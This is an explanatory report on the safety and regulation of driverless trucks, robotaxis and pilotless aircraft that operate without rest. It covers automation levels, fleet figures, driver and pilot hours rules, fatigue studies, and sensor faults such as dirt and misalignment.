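# Safety and oversight of driverless vehicles and pilotless aircraft that run without rest or a human on board

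## What driverless and pilotless operation means, and how far it has got

Driverless and pilotless transport moves people or goods in road vehicles and aircraft that a machine drives or flies, with nobody on board who could take over. It includes robotaxis (driverless taxis that passengers order by phone), heavy trucks that haul freight between depots, cargo aircraft, and small delivery drones. Drivers and pilots get tired, so the law limits how long they may work, and a truck with a single driver stands still for a good part of every day. Machines do not need rest, which is much of the commercial case for driverless freight. Aurora (2026), a Pittsburgh developer of self-driving truck systems, advertises a route of about 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix as too long for one driver to cover within the legal limits.

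Driverless vehicles and pilotless aircraft don't tire, but they can still develop a fault, meet weather they cannot handle or lose their data connection, with no driver or pilot on board to take over. How serious that is depends on what the machine can do for itself and who, if anyone, is monitoring the trip remotely, both of which can vary among machines described as "driverless".

### The driving task and its limits

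Most of the vocabulary comes from the engineering standards body SAE International, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is known in the industry as J3016. It starts from the *dynamic driving task*, which is everything a driver does in real time to move a vehicle through traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to what appears on it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. The task does not include choosing the destination, route or departure time.

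An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform that whole task on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking does not qualify because it acts only briefly. Cruise control that also steers does not qualify either, because the driver still has to watch the road and supervise the system.

Every ADS on the road today works only within an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions its engineers designed it for, such as particular roads, speeds, weather and times of day. Aurora has expanded its trucks' domain through successive software releases. The first covered driverless runs between Dallas and Houston, the second added night driving, the third added El Paso, and the fourth, in February 2026, added rain, fog and heavy wind. Aurora says bad weather constrained its driverless operations in Texas roughly 40% of the time in 2025, so even a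 truck that needs no rest may spend many hours parked.

### Who must act when the system cannot continue

J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Only Levels 3, 4 and 5 involve an ADS. Level 3 differs from Levels 4 and 5 in who must respond when a fault occurs or the vehicle is about to leave its operational design domain. This response is called the *fallback*. SAE International treats driving and fallback as separate abilities, so a system can be good at driving but incapable of performing the fallback.

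At Level 3 the system drives and the person may stop watching the road, but must be ready to take over when the system issues a request to intervene. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request while the person takes the wheel. J3016 gives the example of a traffic-jam feature that comes upon a crash scene. The feature can follow a queue of cars but cannot find a way round the wreckage, so the person steers past. Some Level 3 systems can pull over by themselves when there is an empty shoulder. They remain Level 3 because a person must still take over where there is no shoulder.

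At Level 4, the system must respond to a failure itself. For example, a car confined to a city centre might switch on its hazard lights, move to the side of the road, park and summon help. This stable stop, which lowers the risk of a crash, is called a *minimal risk condition*. A Level 4 vehicle may let a person take over instead, but its designers may prevent this if they think it would make a crash more likely. The same requirement applies at Level 5, without the limits of an operational design domain. Waymo's robotaxis and Aurora's trucks are Level 4, and nobody operates a Level 5 vehicle.

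A level describes the role that the designers intend for the system, so "Level 4" on a data sheet does not show that the fallback works well. J3016 is a voluntary vocabulary and imposes no requirements. Its wording may also change, since its international counterpart, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), has the status "to be revised".

The answer "the system must act" also has a gap at the edge of the domain. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, describe an automated car that reaches a construction site it cannot handle and calls a remote operator, who guides it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can no longer help and the automated driving system (ADS) is in conditions it was not designed for, so neither can reliably bring the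 car to a suitable stop. J3016 does not address this case directly. Brettin and colleagues propose letting a vehicle go, with or without remote help, only where it can still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself. That seems the right criterion, though the evidence for it so far is a worked example, not a road trial.

### Why an airliner's autopilot is a different thing

An airliner's autopilot holds a height, heading and speed, or follows a route the two pilots have entered into the flight computer. It can also land the aircraft at suitably equipped airports. The pilots monitor the flight, talk to air traffic control, and can override the automation at any time. They also decide what to do about a storm ahead, a sick passenger or a closed runway.

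When the autopilot cannot continue, it disconnects, an alarm sounds, and the pilots have to fly immediately. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, the crew lost control of an aircraft that was still flyable, and all 228 people on board died.

SAE's levels of driving automation apply only to road vehicles, so any comparison is loose, but an aircraft autopilot belongs below Level 3. A Level 3 user may look away from the road and gets some seconds' notice before having to take over, whereas airline pilots must keep monitoring the flight and may have to take over without notice. The autopilot therefore does not take the industry most of the way to a pilotless airliner, because engineers would still have to replace the crew's work, including taking over when the automation fails.

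### No rest, nobody on board, nobody watching

People who speak of a machine running "without a human" may mean any of three conditions.

*No rest* means the vehicle or aircraft keeps working longer than one person legally could. It may still stop to refuel, charge or wait for better weather.

In this field, "nobody on board" means nobody on board who could take over. SAE International counts a vehicle as being in driverless operation when it is empty or carries only passengers, so a robotaxi with a family in the back is driverless. The definition also allows a person in the cab of a "driverless" truck, as long as that person's job is to observe and not to drive or stand by as the fallback. So a company's statement that there is "nobody behind the wheel" can be true even if somebody is sitting in another seat.

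*Nobody watching* means that no person follows the trip continuously, though staff may still be reachable. In confusing situations, Waymo's cars can send a question to remote staff, who send back advice while the car continues to drive itself.

The conditions combine in several ways, and most of the combinations exist.

| Longer than one person's legal shift? | Someone on board who can take over? | Someone watching throughout? | A real operation |
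|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | A short-haul airliner on autopilot |
| No | Yes | No | Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 motorway feature on sale in Germany from 2022 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A Singapore to New York flight of about 18 hours, with extra pilots who take turns to rest |
| No | No | Yes | A 12-minute test flight of an empty Cessna Caravan in November 2023, under a remote pilot |
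| Yes | No | Yes | The US Air Force's Global Hawk, a reconnaissance drone that can stay up for more than 30 hours while crews on the ground change shifts |
| Yes | No | No | Waymo's robotaxis, which work day and night |

Two combinations are missing. The first is a vehicle that keeps driving past the legal limit on driving hours while its only driver sleeps on board. Locomation, a Pittsburgh company that has since closed, planned something close to this, in which a driver would rest in a truck that automatically followed a human-driven one. The second is a short run with nobody on board and nobody watching. Any single robotaxi ride fits that description, but with no person involved, there are no working hours to exceed, and the length of the run matters only for the machine's condition.

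Operators of long-haul airliners and the Global Hawk already kept aircraft running without rest by rotating people. Robotaxis are new in that no driver or pilot, on board or on the ground, stays with each trip.

### Robotaxis

This is by far the most advanced form. On 1 September 2026 Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, began service in Tampa, San Diego and Denver, bringing its commercial driverless service to 13 US metropolitan areas. Waymo says little about the size of its fleets. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix and more than 300 in Austin, falling to a few dozen in the newest cities. The ten largest fleets total about 3,600 cars by these estimates, which is consistent with the overall figure of roughly 4,000 that Stumpf (2026),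 in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cites from an October report by the news site Semafor.

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) gives a smaller figure of 2,895 Waymo vehicles. This is the number covered by a query that the US road safety regulator opened in November into the vehicles' behaviour near school buses, not a count of the whole fleet.

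In California, where operators report to the state's utilities commission, the use of these cars is better documented than their number. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, gives 1,528,823 driverless rides for September 2026, about 51,000 a day. With 2,100 or more cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles, that is roughly 24 rides per car per day, which would be a lot for one human driver. Nearly half of the miles carried no passenger, so the cars spent much of their working day with nobody inside.

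According to Semafor's unnamed sources, Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. Waymo would have to add about 400 cars a week from 20 October to reach the first target, then only about 230 a week through 2027 to reach the second. The 2026 target is somewhat doubtful because it is odd for a growth plan to need its fastest pace first.

Waymo is not alone. In China, Baidu reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week for its Apollo Go service in October 2025.

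### Trucks

Driverless trucks are far fewer, and it is harder to say how many run with an empty cab. Aurora put its first driverless trucks into service in April 2025 but soon put a person back in the cab at the request of one of its manufacturing partners. Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (2026) records ten trucks in December 2025 and a smaller fleet in early 2026. It also records a human still in the cab in February, so all of Aurora's commercial trucks had somebody aboard at the start of 2026.

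In May, Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) promised a new fleet that would run "without a partner-requested observer". The company had planned to start running without an observer in the second quarter; FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reported the launch of the new trucks on 23 July. By 28 October, Aurora was hauling freight "with nobody behind the wheel", its chief executive said, and had built more than 20 driverless trucks that were about to join the fleet, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* (2026). On 4 December, *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026), on a German investors' site, still put the number at more than 20 "built or in the fleet". None of these counts separates trucks that carry an observer from those that do not. Aurora probably had tens of trucks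 at most running with empty cabs in late 2026.

Aurora's targets are much larger, with 200 driverless trucks planned by the end of 2026 and 30,000 by 2030. The 2026 target looks out of reach on the company's own schedule. Going from 20 trucks to 200 in the nine weeks after 28 October would take 20 new trucks every week from the start, and Aurora expected to reach that rate only in early December. The required rate would be lower if the count of 20 excluded trucks already in service. Aurora's orders are also less firm than the headlines suggest. Its agreement with the carrier Charger Logistics is a non-binding letter of intent for up to 500 trucks, as *Aurora Innovation Aktie* points out, though Land Line wrote that Charger had "agreed to own and operate" 500.

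Kodiak, another US developer, has hauled sand with nobody in the cab on private roads in the West Texas oilfields since early 2025. On public highways, it has delivered more than 1,300 loads for the furniture retailer IKEA over four years, all with a safety observer aboard. In October 2026, Kodiak announced that IKEA runs without an observer were "only months away" (Land Line, *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027*, 2026). Those runs are still planned, so they should not be counted as driverless trucks in service.

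Other activity is at an earlier stage or less clearly described. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported on 8 October that Volvo and its partners had launched a service in Texas. Popa's *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (2026) reported in August that Aurora and Kodiak also hold the state's first permits for autonomous trucks. The permits cover testing. Days earlier, the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, had sued to have the underlying rules repealed.

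### Aircraft

Small drones are the part of aviation where pilotless service is routine. Flying *beyond visual line of sight* means the operator cannot see the aircraft and relies on instruments, a data link and the drone's own automation. The American company Zipline has delivered blood this way in Rwanda since 2016, and by January 2026 it had made more than two million deliveries of all kinds across several countries. Operators of such drones supervise the flights rather than steer them, and one person may oversee several aircraft at once.

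Pilotless cargo aircraft of a conventional size have a more limited record. The US Marines used a pilotless version of the K-MAX helicopter to carry supplies in Afghanistan from 2011 to 2014, in airspace that the military controlled. In civil aviation, the Cessna Caravan in the table above, a single-engined turboprop that small freight carriers use widely, belonged to the Californian company Reliable Robotics. During its demonstration flight, the remote pilot sat about 50 miles away. Earlier in 2023, the US aviation regulator had accepted the company's plan for certifying its system. This established what the company must prove but did not permit it to carry freight.

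## What rest rules are for, and whether the reason lapses with a machine

Aurora's route between Fort Worth and Phoenix takes about 15 hours to drive, but US law limits truck drivers to 11 hours of driving before they must take 10 hours off. In February 2026, Aurora announced that it had validated driverless runs on the route and said that doing without mandatory rest could cut transit times "nearly in half".

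This is a little generous. A solo driver who drives for as long as the law allows needs about 25.5 hours for the trip, including 15 hours of driving, a half-hour break and 10 hours off. A truck that drives straight through saves about 40% of that. Two drivers who take turns driving and sleeping in the bunk could also finish in little more than 15 hours, because *hours-of-service rules*, which limit how long a commercial driver may drive and be on duty, apply to the driver and not to the truck. Aurora therefore offers roughly the speed of a two-person team without the drivers' wages.

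### The observer on the Phoenix route

When Aurora announced the route, a spokesperson told the trade magazine Overdrive that an observer would ride along for now and that the trucks would comply with hours-of-service rules. Taken at face value, this meant the trucks would stop for the observer to rest, even though the trucks themselves did not need to.

It is not entirely clear how far the limits on working hours apply to observers in driverless trucks. In Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* (2026), Aurora says its observers do not have to follow the limits on driving time, because the automated driving system does all the driving. As holders of commercial licences, they remain subject to the "on-duty" rules, and company policy gives them meal and toilet breaks. John Sova of the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of truck inspectors, went further. He told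 the magazine that an observer who does not interact with the vehicle is not subject to the hours limits at all, whereas a safety driver who is there to intervene is.

The two accounts may be closer than they seem. Federal rules count nearly all of a driver's time in a truck outside the sleeper berth as on-duty time, but after too many hours on duty they forbid only driving, not other work. On that reading, an observer who never touches the controls could lawfully sit through a 15-hour trip, though the hours would count towards his weekly total if he later drove a truck himself.

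Aurora has since removed the observer from some of its trucks. Its partner, the truck maker PACCAR, had wanted somebody behind the wheel because the trucks still contained prototype parts, according to ABC15's *Aurora ready to roll out driverless trucks in Phoenix* (2026). Aurora's second-generation trucks, on a different manufacturer's chassis, have nobody in the front seats. A member of the roadside assistance team may still ride in the rear seat on some trips, Lockridge (2026) reports in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*. Aurora says that this person neither drives nor supervises the driving.

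However, those trucks started on the route between Dallas and Houston, which takes about four hours, so one driver can easily cover it within a legal shift. Aurora planned to extend them to the rest of its network, including Phoenix. In October, Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?* still described driverless trucking as concentrated on defined corridors such as the Dallas–Houston motorway. It is therefore uncertain whether any Aurora truck had made the full 1,000-mile run, where the rest rules matter most, with an empty cab by late 2026.

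### Truck drivers' hours

The US limits come from Part 395 of the federal motor carrier safety regulations. FMCSA, the federal agency that regulates interstate trucking, last revised them substantially in 2020. The EU sets its limits in Regulation 561/2006, which it amended in 2020. Since 1 July 2026 the regulation has also covered vans of more than 2.5 tonnes that carry goods across borders; the threshold for other goods vehicles is 3.5 tonnes.

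| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Daily driving | 11 hours | 9 hours, or 10 hours twice a week |
| Working day | No driving after the 14th hour since coming on duty | No fixed window, but the daily rest must fit within 24 hours of the end of the last one |
| Break | 30 minutes after 8 hours' driving | 45 minutes after 4.5 hours' driving |
| Daily rest | 10 consecutive hours off duty | 11 hours, or 9 hours up to three times between weekly rests |
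| Weekly cap | No driving after 60 hours on duty in 7 days, or 70 hours in 8 days | 56 hours' driving in a week and 90 hours in two weeks |
| Weekly rest | None required, but 34 consecutive hours off resets the weekly count | 45 hours, which a driver may cut to 24 in some weeks and make up later |

Both systems have exceptions. In the US, a driver who runs into unexpected bad weather or traffic may drive up to two hours more, within a longer working day. A driver with a bunk may split the 10 hours off into two periods that add up to 10, one of at least 7 hours in the bunk and the other of at least 2 hours in the bunk or elsewhere. Short-haul drivers who stay within 150 air miles of their base are exempt from some requirements.

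Since 2020, US drivers have been able to spend the 30-minute break on other work, such as loading or paperwork, so it interrupts driving without necessarily giving them any rest.

Regulation 561/2006 defines a driver as anyone who drives the vehicle, even briefly, or whose duties include riding in it to be available to drive. This definition is close to Sova's distinction. A standby driver in a European automated truck would come under the regulation's limits, but a person who could not take over probably would not.

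### How much tiredness contributes to truck crashes

The Large Truck Crash Causation Study is the main US attempt to find out why serious truck crashes happen. FMCSA and the national road safety agency sent investigators to 963 crashes at 24 sites in 17 states between April 2001 and December 2003. Each crash involved a large truck and killed or visibly injured someone. The investigators interviewed drivers and witnesses, inspected the vehicles, and used each driver's recent sleep and work history to judge whether the driver was tired.

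In their 2006 report to Congress, the agencies estimated that 13% of the trucks had a tired driver. Investigators also assigned each crash a "critical reason", the failure that made it unavoidable. They were about eight times as likely to assign it to a truck with a tired driver as to a truck without one.

The study included only trucks that had crashed, so it cannot show how many tired drivers got home safely. The eightfold figure therefore does not mean that tiredness makes a crash eight times as likely. The study also provides little evidence about the present limits, because its fieldwork ended days before the US raised the driving limit from 10 hours to 11 in January 2004.

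Other estimates vary widely. In 1990 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named fatigue as a probable cause in 31% of 182 crashes that killed the truck driver. That sample over-represents crashes in which the driver falls asleep and leaves the road. In 2016 a National Academies panel estimated that perhaps 10% to 20% of truck and bus crashes involve fatigue. If that is about right, a driver that never got tired would still have to deal with the causes of at least four in five of these crashes.

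Naturalistic studies, in which researchers fit cameras and sensors to vehicles in ordinary service, come closer to answering how long is too long to drive. *The Impact of Driving, Non-Driving Work, and Rest Breaks on Driving Performance in Commercial Motor Vehicle Operations* (Blanco and colleagues, 2011) used recordings of about 100 drivers over some 735,000 miles to compare the rate of safety-critical events, such as near-crashes, sudden swerves and unintended lane departures, in each hour of driving. The rate rose over the shift but did not differ significantly between the 10th and 11th hours. It fell by roughly 30% to 50% in the hour after a break, depending on the kind of break.

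In the same year, Jovanis and colleagues studied real crashes instead of near misses and reached a less reassuring result about the 11th hour. They compared the logbooks of drivers who had crashed with those of drivers who had not. Among drivers whose trucks carried small shipments for many customers, the odds of a crash rose with time at the wheel and were highest in the 11th hour.

Both studies found that risk rises with hours of driving and that breaks help. Neither found a sudden jump in risk at 11 hours, and neither could measure the risk in the 12th or 15th hour, because the law barred the drivers from driving that long. The drivers who reached the 11th hour may also have been those who still felt alert. The exact limit is therefore a policy choice, which helps explain why the EU could settle on 9 hours and the US on 11.

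In the *Commercial Motor Vehicle Driver Fatigue and Alertness Study* (1996), Wylie and colleagues monitored 80 drivers in the US and Canada and found that time of day predicted drowsiness better than hours spent driving. US limits on truck drivers' hours nevertheless don't vary with the time of day.

### Pilots' hours and the crash near Buffalo

The rules for pilots do take the time of day into account, partly because of the crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407 on 12 February 2009. The turboprop, flying from Newark, stalled on its approach to Buffalo and crashed into a house, killing all 49 people on board and one person on the ground.

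The NTSB found that the captain had responded to a stall warning by pulling the control column back when he needed to lower the nose. The night before the flight, the first officer had travelled from Seattle, changing aircraft in Memphis, to start work at Newark. The captain had spent that night in the airline's crew room, where he logged into a company computer shortly after 3 a.m. The NTSB concluded in 2010 that fatigue had probably impaired both pilots, but it could not determine how much this contributed to their mistakes and did not include fatigue in the probable cause. The board's chairman, Deborah Hersman, disagreed and wanted it listed as a contributing factor.

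So the accident is weaker evidence for duty limits than its role in creating them suggests. The pilots' main problem was where and when they had slept, and limits on working hours can't ensure that pilots sleep. Even so, the victims' families campaigned for reform, and in 2010 Congress ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to write new limits based on sleep research. These became Part 117 of the federal aviation regulations, which took effect in January 2014. The EU's equivalent, an amendment to Regulation 965/2012, has applied since February 2016.

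Both sets of rules limit the *flight duty period*, the time from when a pilot reports for duty to the end of the last flight. The table gives the main limits for a two-pilot crew used to the local time zone.

| | United States, passenger airlines | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Flight duty period | 9 to 14 hours, depending on start time and number of flights | 9 to 13 hours on the same basis, with an extra hour up to twice in 7 days |
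| Flying within it | 9 hours, or 8 for pilots who report between 8 p.m. and 5 a.m. | No separate daily limit |
| Rest beforehand | 10 hours, with the chance of 8 hours' uninterrupted sleep | As long as the previous duty, and at least 12 hours at home base or 10 elsewhere |
| Weekly cap | 60 hours of flight duty in 168 hours | 60 hours of duty in 7 days |
| Longer caps on flying | 100 hours in 28 days and 1,000 hours in 365 days | 100 hours in 28 days and 900 hours in a calendar year |

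Airlines may exceed the daily limits by adding pilots and a place to sleep. Under the US rules, a crew of four with proper bunks can have a flight duty period of up to 19 hours.

Regulators weigh the danger of fatigue against money when they set limits on duty hours. The FAA left cargo airlines out of Part 117 after calculating that the cost of including them would far exceed the benefit. Cargo pilots get as tired as other pilots, but an accident on a cargo flight kills fewer people. Under the older rules that still apply to many cargo airlines, two pilots may be on duty for up to 16 hours in 24.

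### The argument for letting the limits lapse

Part 395 restricts drivers, and on Sova's explanation it already does not cover a truck with no driver and no standby. No rest rule would therefore have to be repealed for such a truck to run through the night. Regulators have to decide whether to leave these trucks without a substitute for the rest rules or to write something new, such as the exemptions and conditions that companies and agencies have proposed.

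Rest rules have no purpose on a driverless truck if three things are true: the rules exist only to control fatigue, a machine does not tire, and no tired person remains in the system. Each needs separate support, and a company that shows only that its computer does not tire has established only the second.

### Whether the limits exist only to control fatigue

European rest rules for drivers serve more than road safety. Article 1 of Regulation 561/2006 gives its aims as fair competition between forms of inland transport, better working conditions, and road safety. The rules on working conditions go well beyond keeping drivers alert. Drivers may not take their full weekly rest in the cab, and hauliers must organise work so that drivers can return home at least every four weeks.

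US law also requires the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) to make sure that driving a truck does not damage the driver's health. In 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the agency's new hours rules because the agency had not considered drivers' health.

An empty cab has no driver, so the law's aims of protecting a driver's health and home life lapse along with its aim of preventing fatigue.

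Competition is a different matter, because rest costs money and the limits make every haulier bear that cost. In FOX 10 Phoenix's *Driverless semi-trucks begin 1,000-mile runs between Phoenix and Texas*, the owner of a car-hauling company says that having to accommodate drivers' 10 hours off "kind of does hurt us". If his competitors' trucks need no rest, he bears a cost that they do not, and limits that once put hauliers on an equal footing would favour those with driverless trucks. Railways would also face a road competitor that the EU's legislators did not have in mind in 2006.

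Fairness seems a poor reason to make a driverless truck stand idle for 11 hours. The competition rules were meant to stop firms from winning business by overworking people, which a driverless truck doesn't do. If governments want to protect railways or small hauliers, tolls and taxes are better tools. A more practical worry is that companies competing with trucks that run day and night will have a stronger reason to press their remaining drivers to exceed the limits, so enforcement for human drivers may need to become stricter as automation spreads.

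Stops also give drivers a chance to check their loads, a purpose that no hours rule mentions. A separate US regulation requires drivers to check the load and its fastenings within the first 50 miles, and again whenever they change duty status, after 3 hours' driving or after 150 miles, whichever comes first. On a 1,000-mile trip this means at least seven checks, though sealed trailers are exempt. Drivers must also be satisfied before setting off that the brakes, tyres and lights are in good order.

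In the Large Truck Crash Causation Study, 29% of the trucks had brake problems, more than twice the share with a tired driver, and about 4% had cargo that had shifted. The figures do not show that roadside checks would have prevented those crashes, and many drivers probably do the checks badly. But breaks give someone a regular chance to walk round the truck and notice a hot wheel or a loose strap. A truck that runs for 15 hours without stopping loses those chances unless its operator replaces them, whatever happens to the hours limits.

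### Whether a machine tires

An ADS does not get sleepy or lose attention at 3 a.m., but the argument also requires its risk to stay level as the hours pass. Sensors collect dirt, brakes and tyres heat up and wear, and faults can stay hidden until the failed part is needed. These problems could produce the same rise in risk that Blanco and colleagues found in people.

Developers could test this with the same method, by counting faults, hard braking and near misses for each hour since the last inspection and checking whether the rate rises. They would have to compare hours driven in similar conditions. If trucks always leave Fort Worth in the morning, the 14th hour always falls at night and on the same stretch of road, so a higher rate in that hour might be due to the darkness or the road rather than the machine's condition.

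There is too little public data to show whether a driverless truck's risk of collision rises late in a long trip. By October 2026 Aurora had completed more than 500,000 driverless miles, by its own count, and in July it reported no collisions attributed to its system. Its announcements give a total, not a rate for each hour of a trip. Even if all those miles had been on trips to or from Phoenix, only about 130,000 would have come after the 11th hour. The real figure must be much smaller, since many of the trips were shorter ones between Dallas and Houston. With so few late miles, a record of no collisions is consistent with a risk that stays flat and also with one that doubles.

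A rising curve would be a reason to limit the time between inspections, and that limit would have to be based on the data. Rest would not help, because a machine does not recover by standing still.

### Whether a tired person remains

People can still make mistakes that endanger a trip when the cab is empty. Technicians inspect the truck before it leaves, workers secure the load, and remote staff may respond to queries from the system along the way. Some trips also still have a person in the cab. Overdrive reported that in February 2026 Aurora still needed a safety operator on board for deliveries directly to customers' sites. By Sova's explanation, the ordinary hours limits apply to that operator.

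To show that no tired person remains, an operator would have to list everyone whose error could lead to a crash, then show for each that their hours are limited to suit the task or that something else would catch the error in time. If time of day matters as much as Wylie and colleagues found, round-the-clock trucking takes drivers off the road during the worst hours of the night but puts more technicians and remote staff to work then. A remote assistant watching several trucks at 4 a.m. could be as drowsy as a driver.

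Aviation rules already cover some of these jobs. US rules generally limit airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground, to 10 consecutive hours of duty, and entitle maintenance workers to at least 24 consecutive hours off in every seven days or the equivalent over a month. Part 395 has no comparable rule for a truck mechanic or a remote assistant who never drives.

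## What goes wrong in a machine that runs without a break

A night's sleep clears most of a driver's fatigue, but no single remedy restores a machine, because its problems have separate causes. Washing a camera does not help a program that is running out of memory, and restarting the program does not fix a worn brake. Some problems build up after the last wash, others after the last restart, alignment or test, so the length of the current trip is a poor guide to a truck's condition.

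In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) catalogue a wide range of faults in outward-facing sensors, including cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They group the faults by origin into hardware, environment, calibration, software, or a combination. They also built 94 software routines that corrupt recorded sensor data to imitate the faults, so that developers can test whether a driving system detects them. The catalogue contains no failure rates, so operators cannot use it to work out which fault is most likely fifteen hours into a trip.

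### Wear and heat

A lidar's laser weakens with age, which shortens the sensor's range. Its light detector loses sensitivity, and in models with a rotating scanner, wear can narrow the field of view and make the picture coarser. Most radars have no moving parts, but their amplifiers can lose strength. These changes are gradual, and a single 15-hour trip probably adds little to them.

Parts wear out sooner in a machine that runs without rest. A truck that runs 20 hours a day accumulates nearly twice as many hours in a year as one that runs 11. If both were serviced on the same calendar schedule, the busier truck would get almost twice as much use between inspections, so operators need to schedule maintenance by hours or miles.

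Heat acts faster. Possenti and colleagues list studies in which temperature changes threw lidars and radars out of calibration, and describe how heat can deform a radar's housing and shift its beam. A machine does not generally recover by standing still, but heat is a partial exception because a hot part cools down. A part under steady load usually reaches a stable temperature fairly early in a trip. After that, afternoon sun or a long climb probably affects its temperature more than the hours since departure.

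*VALISENS* (2025), a paper on a multi-sensor system for automated driving, reports initial tests that repeatedly heated and cooled camera equipment to speed up its ageing. The tests found no significant gradual loss of sharpness or alignment, so the system's monitor was designed to look for problems that affect the picture immediately, such as dirt, ice, fogging and permanent defects in the image sensor. The tests did not cover a lidar's moving parts, brakes or tyres. A driver may feel a vibration from a damaged tyre or smell hot brakes, but an empty cab needs instruments to detect these faults.

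### Dirty sensors

Dirt can build up within a single trip. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) describes how mud splashes, dust and road debris gradually cover a camera lens, and it adds simulated dirt at three levels of severity to a public collection of recorded drives. Like real dirt, the simulated dirt shows up more in the bright parts of the picture. A slightly dirty lens might therefore cause little trouble for hours, until the truck drives into a low sun.

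VALISENS tested on the road how a damaged or obstructed lens affects an object detector. The detector's mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when it finds more real objects and reports fewer false ones, was 0.65 with a clear lens, 0.54 with a broken lens and 0.28 with a lens partly covered by a leaf. The leaf lowered the score much more than the breakage did, although a leaf is far easier to remove. The test used a single detector and a controlled obstruction, so a truck with several overlapping cameras should see a smaller drop when one is covered.

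Developers can fit washers and wipers to the sensors, but the system has to recognise that a lens is dirty before cleaning it, and the washer tank can run out on a long trip. Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, compared programs that mark the dirty parts of an image pixel by pixel with programs that judge it in larger tiles, and found that the pixel-level programs did better.

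They also found two defects in WoodScape, the public dataset they used for the comparison. Some of its labels are imprecise, and it contains data leakage, meaning that information from the test images reaches the program during training. A program can then score well on the test but be worse at recognising dirt in new images, so published scores on the original dataset are likely to be too high.

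### Misaligned sensors

An ADS needs to know exactly where each sensor is pointing. Vibration and temperature changes can shift a sensor slowly, and a knock or a repair can shift it suddenly. If a lidar points 2 degrees too far left or right, the system will place a vehicle 100 metres ahead about 3.5 metres to one side of its true position. That is nearly the full width of an American motorway lane, so the system could brake for a car in the next lane or fail to brake for one in its own.

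Slow drift is hard to notice because the system keeps working while its sensors gradually begin to disagree. Possenti and colleagues point out that software that combines sensor data can hide the problem by giving less weight to a degraded sensor without identifying the faulty part. The truck then drives normally but with less protection than its designers intended.

*FlowCalib* (Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp, 2026) describes a program trained to detect a misaligned lidar from the way stationary objects appear to move. When a vehicle drives straight towards a lamp post, the post should appear to come straight towards the sensor, but if the sensor is crooked, the post also appears to drift sideways. The researchers tested the program on recorded drives after adding alignment errors of 0.5 to 5 degrees.

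The program judged 81% of samples correctly. It caught 90% of errors above 2 degrees and about 80% of smaller ones. But it caught only 25% of errors in which the lidar was tilted purely up or down, because such a tilt shifts every part of the scene in much the same way. It also raised a false alarm for 26% of correctly aligned samples.

That false alarm rate would be a serious problem in service. Suppose one truck in 1,000 has a misaligned lidar. A single check of all 1,000 would flag about 262 sound trucks and probably the faulty one, so only about one alarm in 300 would be genuine. Combining many checks over a drive would help if the mistakes were random, but would help less if the same kind of road kept producing the same mistake. The researchers also made the test easier than real traffic by using the dataset's labels to remove moving objects from the scene.

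Other researchers want the vehicle to realign its sensors as it drives. *RLCNet* (2025) does this for lidar, radar and cameras together, with average errors below 0.25 degrees and 1.5 centimetres. An error of 0.25 degrees shifts the measured position of an object 100 metres away by about 44 centimetres, which is usually too little to place the object in the wrong lane.

Automatic realignment can make matters worse. Many programs treat any mismatch between a camera and a lidar as a lidar error, so if the camera has moved, they adjust the sensor that was right. Tahiraj and colleagues show that this mistake is serious, since four object detectors lost much more accuracy when the lidar was misaligned than when the camera was misaligned by the same amount.

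Two papers from late 2026 examine when a vehicle should accept a correction to its sensor alignment. *CalibSwitch* (2026) keeps the latest estimate of the alignment separate from the one in use, because passing traffic or a sparse scene can make a momentary estimate unreliable. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) adds a confidence check meant to block harmful corrections. It tests the check on artificial drift and reports a negative result for an extension that tracks the vehicle's own movement. Self-diagnosis of sensors is promising, but these results are not strong enough to justify dropping regular human inspections.

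### Conditions that change along the way

A truck in perfect order can still meet conditions it was not designed for, and this is more likely on a longer trip. If the chance of meeting a storm or road closure that the system cannot handle is 2% in any hour, the chance of meeting at least one is about 8% on the four-hour run between Dallas and Houston and about 26% on a 15-hour run to Phoenix. Updated forecasts and places to stop before reaching the storm or closure would reduce the risk, but inspecting the truck on the way would not, because the risk per hour is the same on both routes.

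Fort Worth has about 14 hours of daylight at midsummer and 10 at midwinter, so for most of the year a 15-hour run includes some night driving whatever time it starts. Lidar and radar work in the dark, but cameras depend on the available light. Fog, rain and snow scatter a lidar's laser pulses and reduce a camera's contrast. Radar works fairly well in them but can detect false objects when its signal bounces off reflective surfaces.

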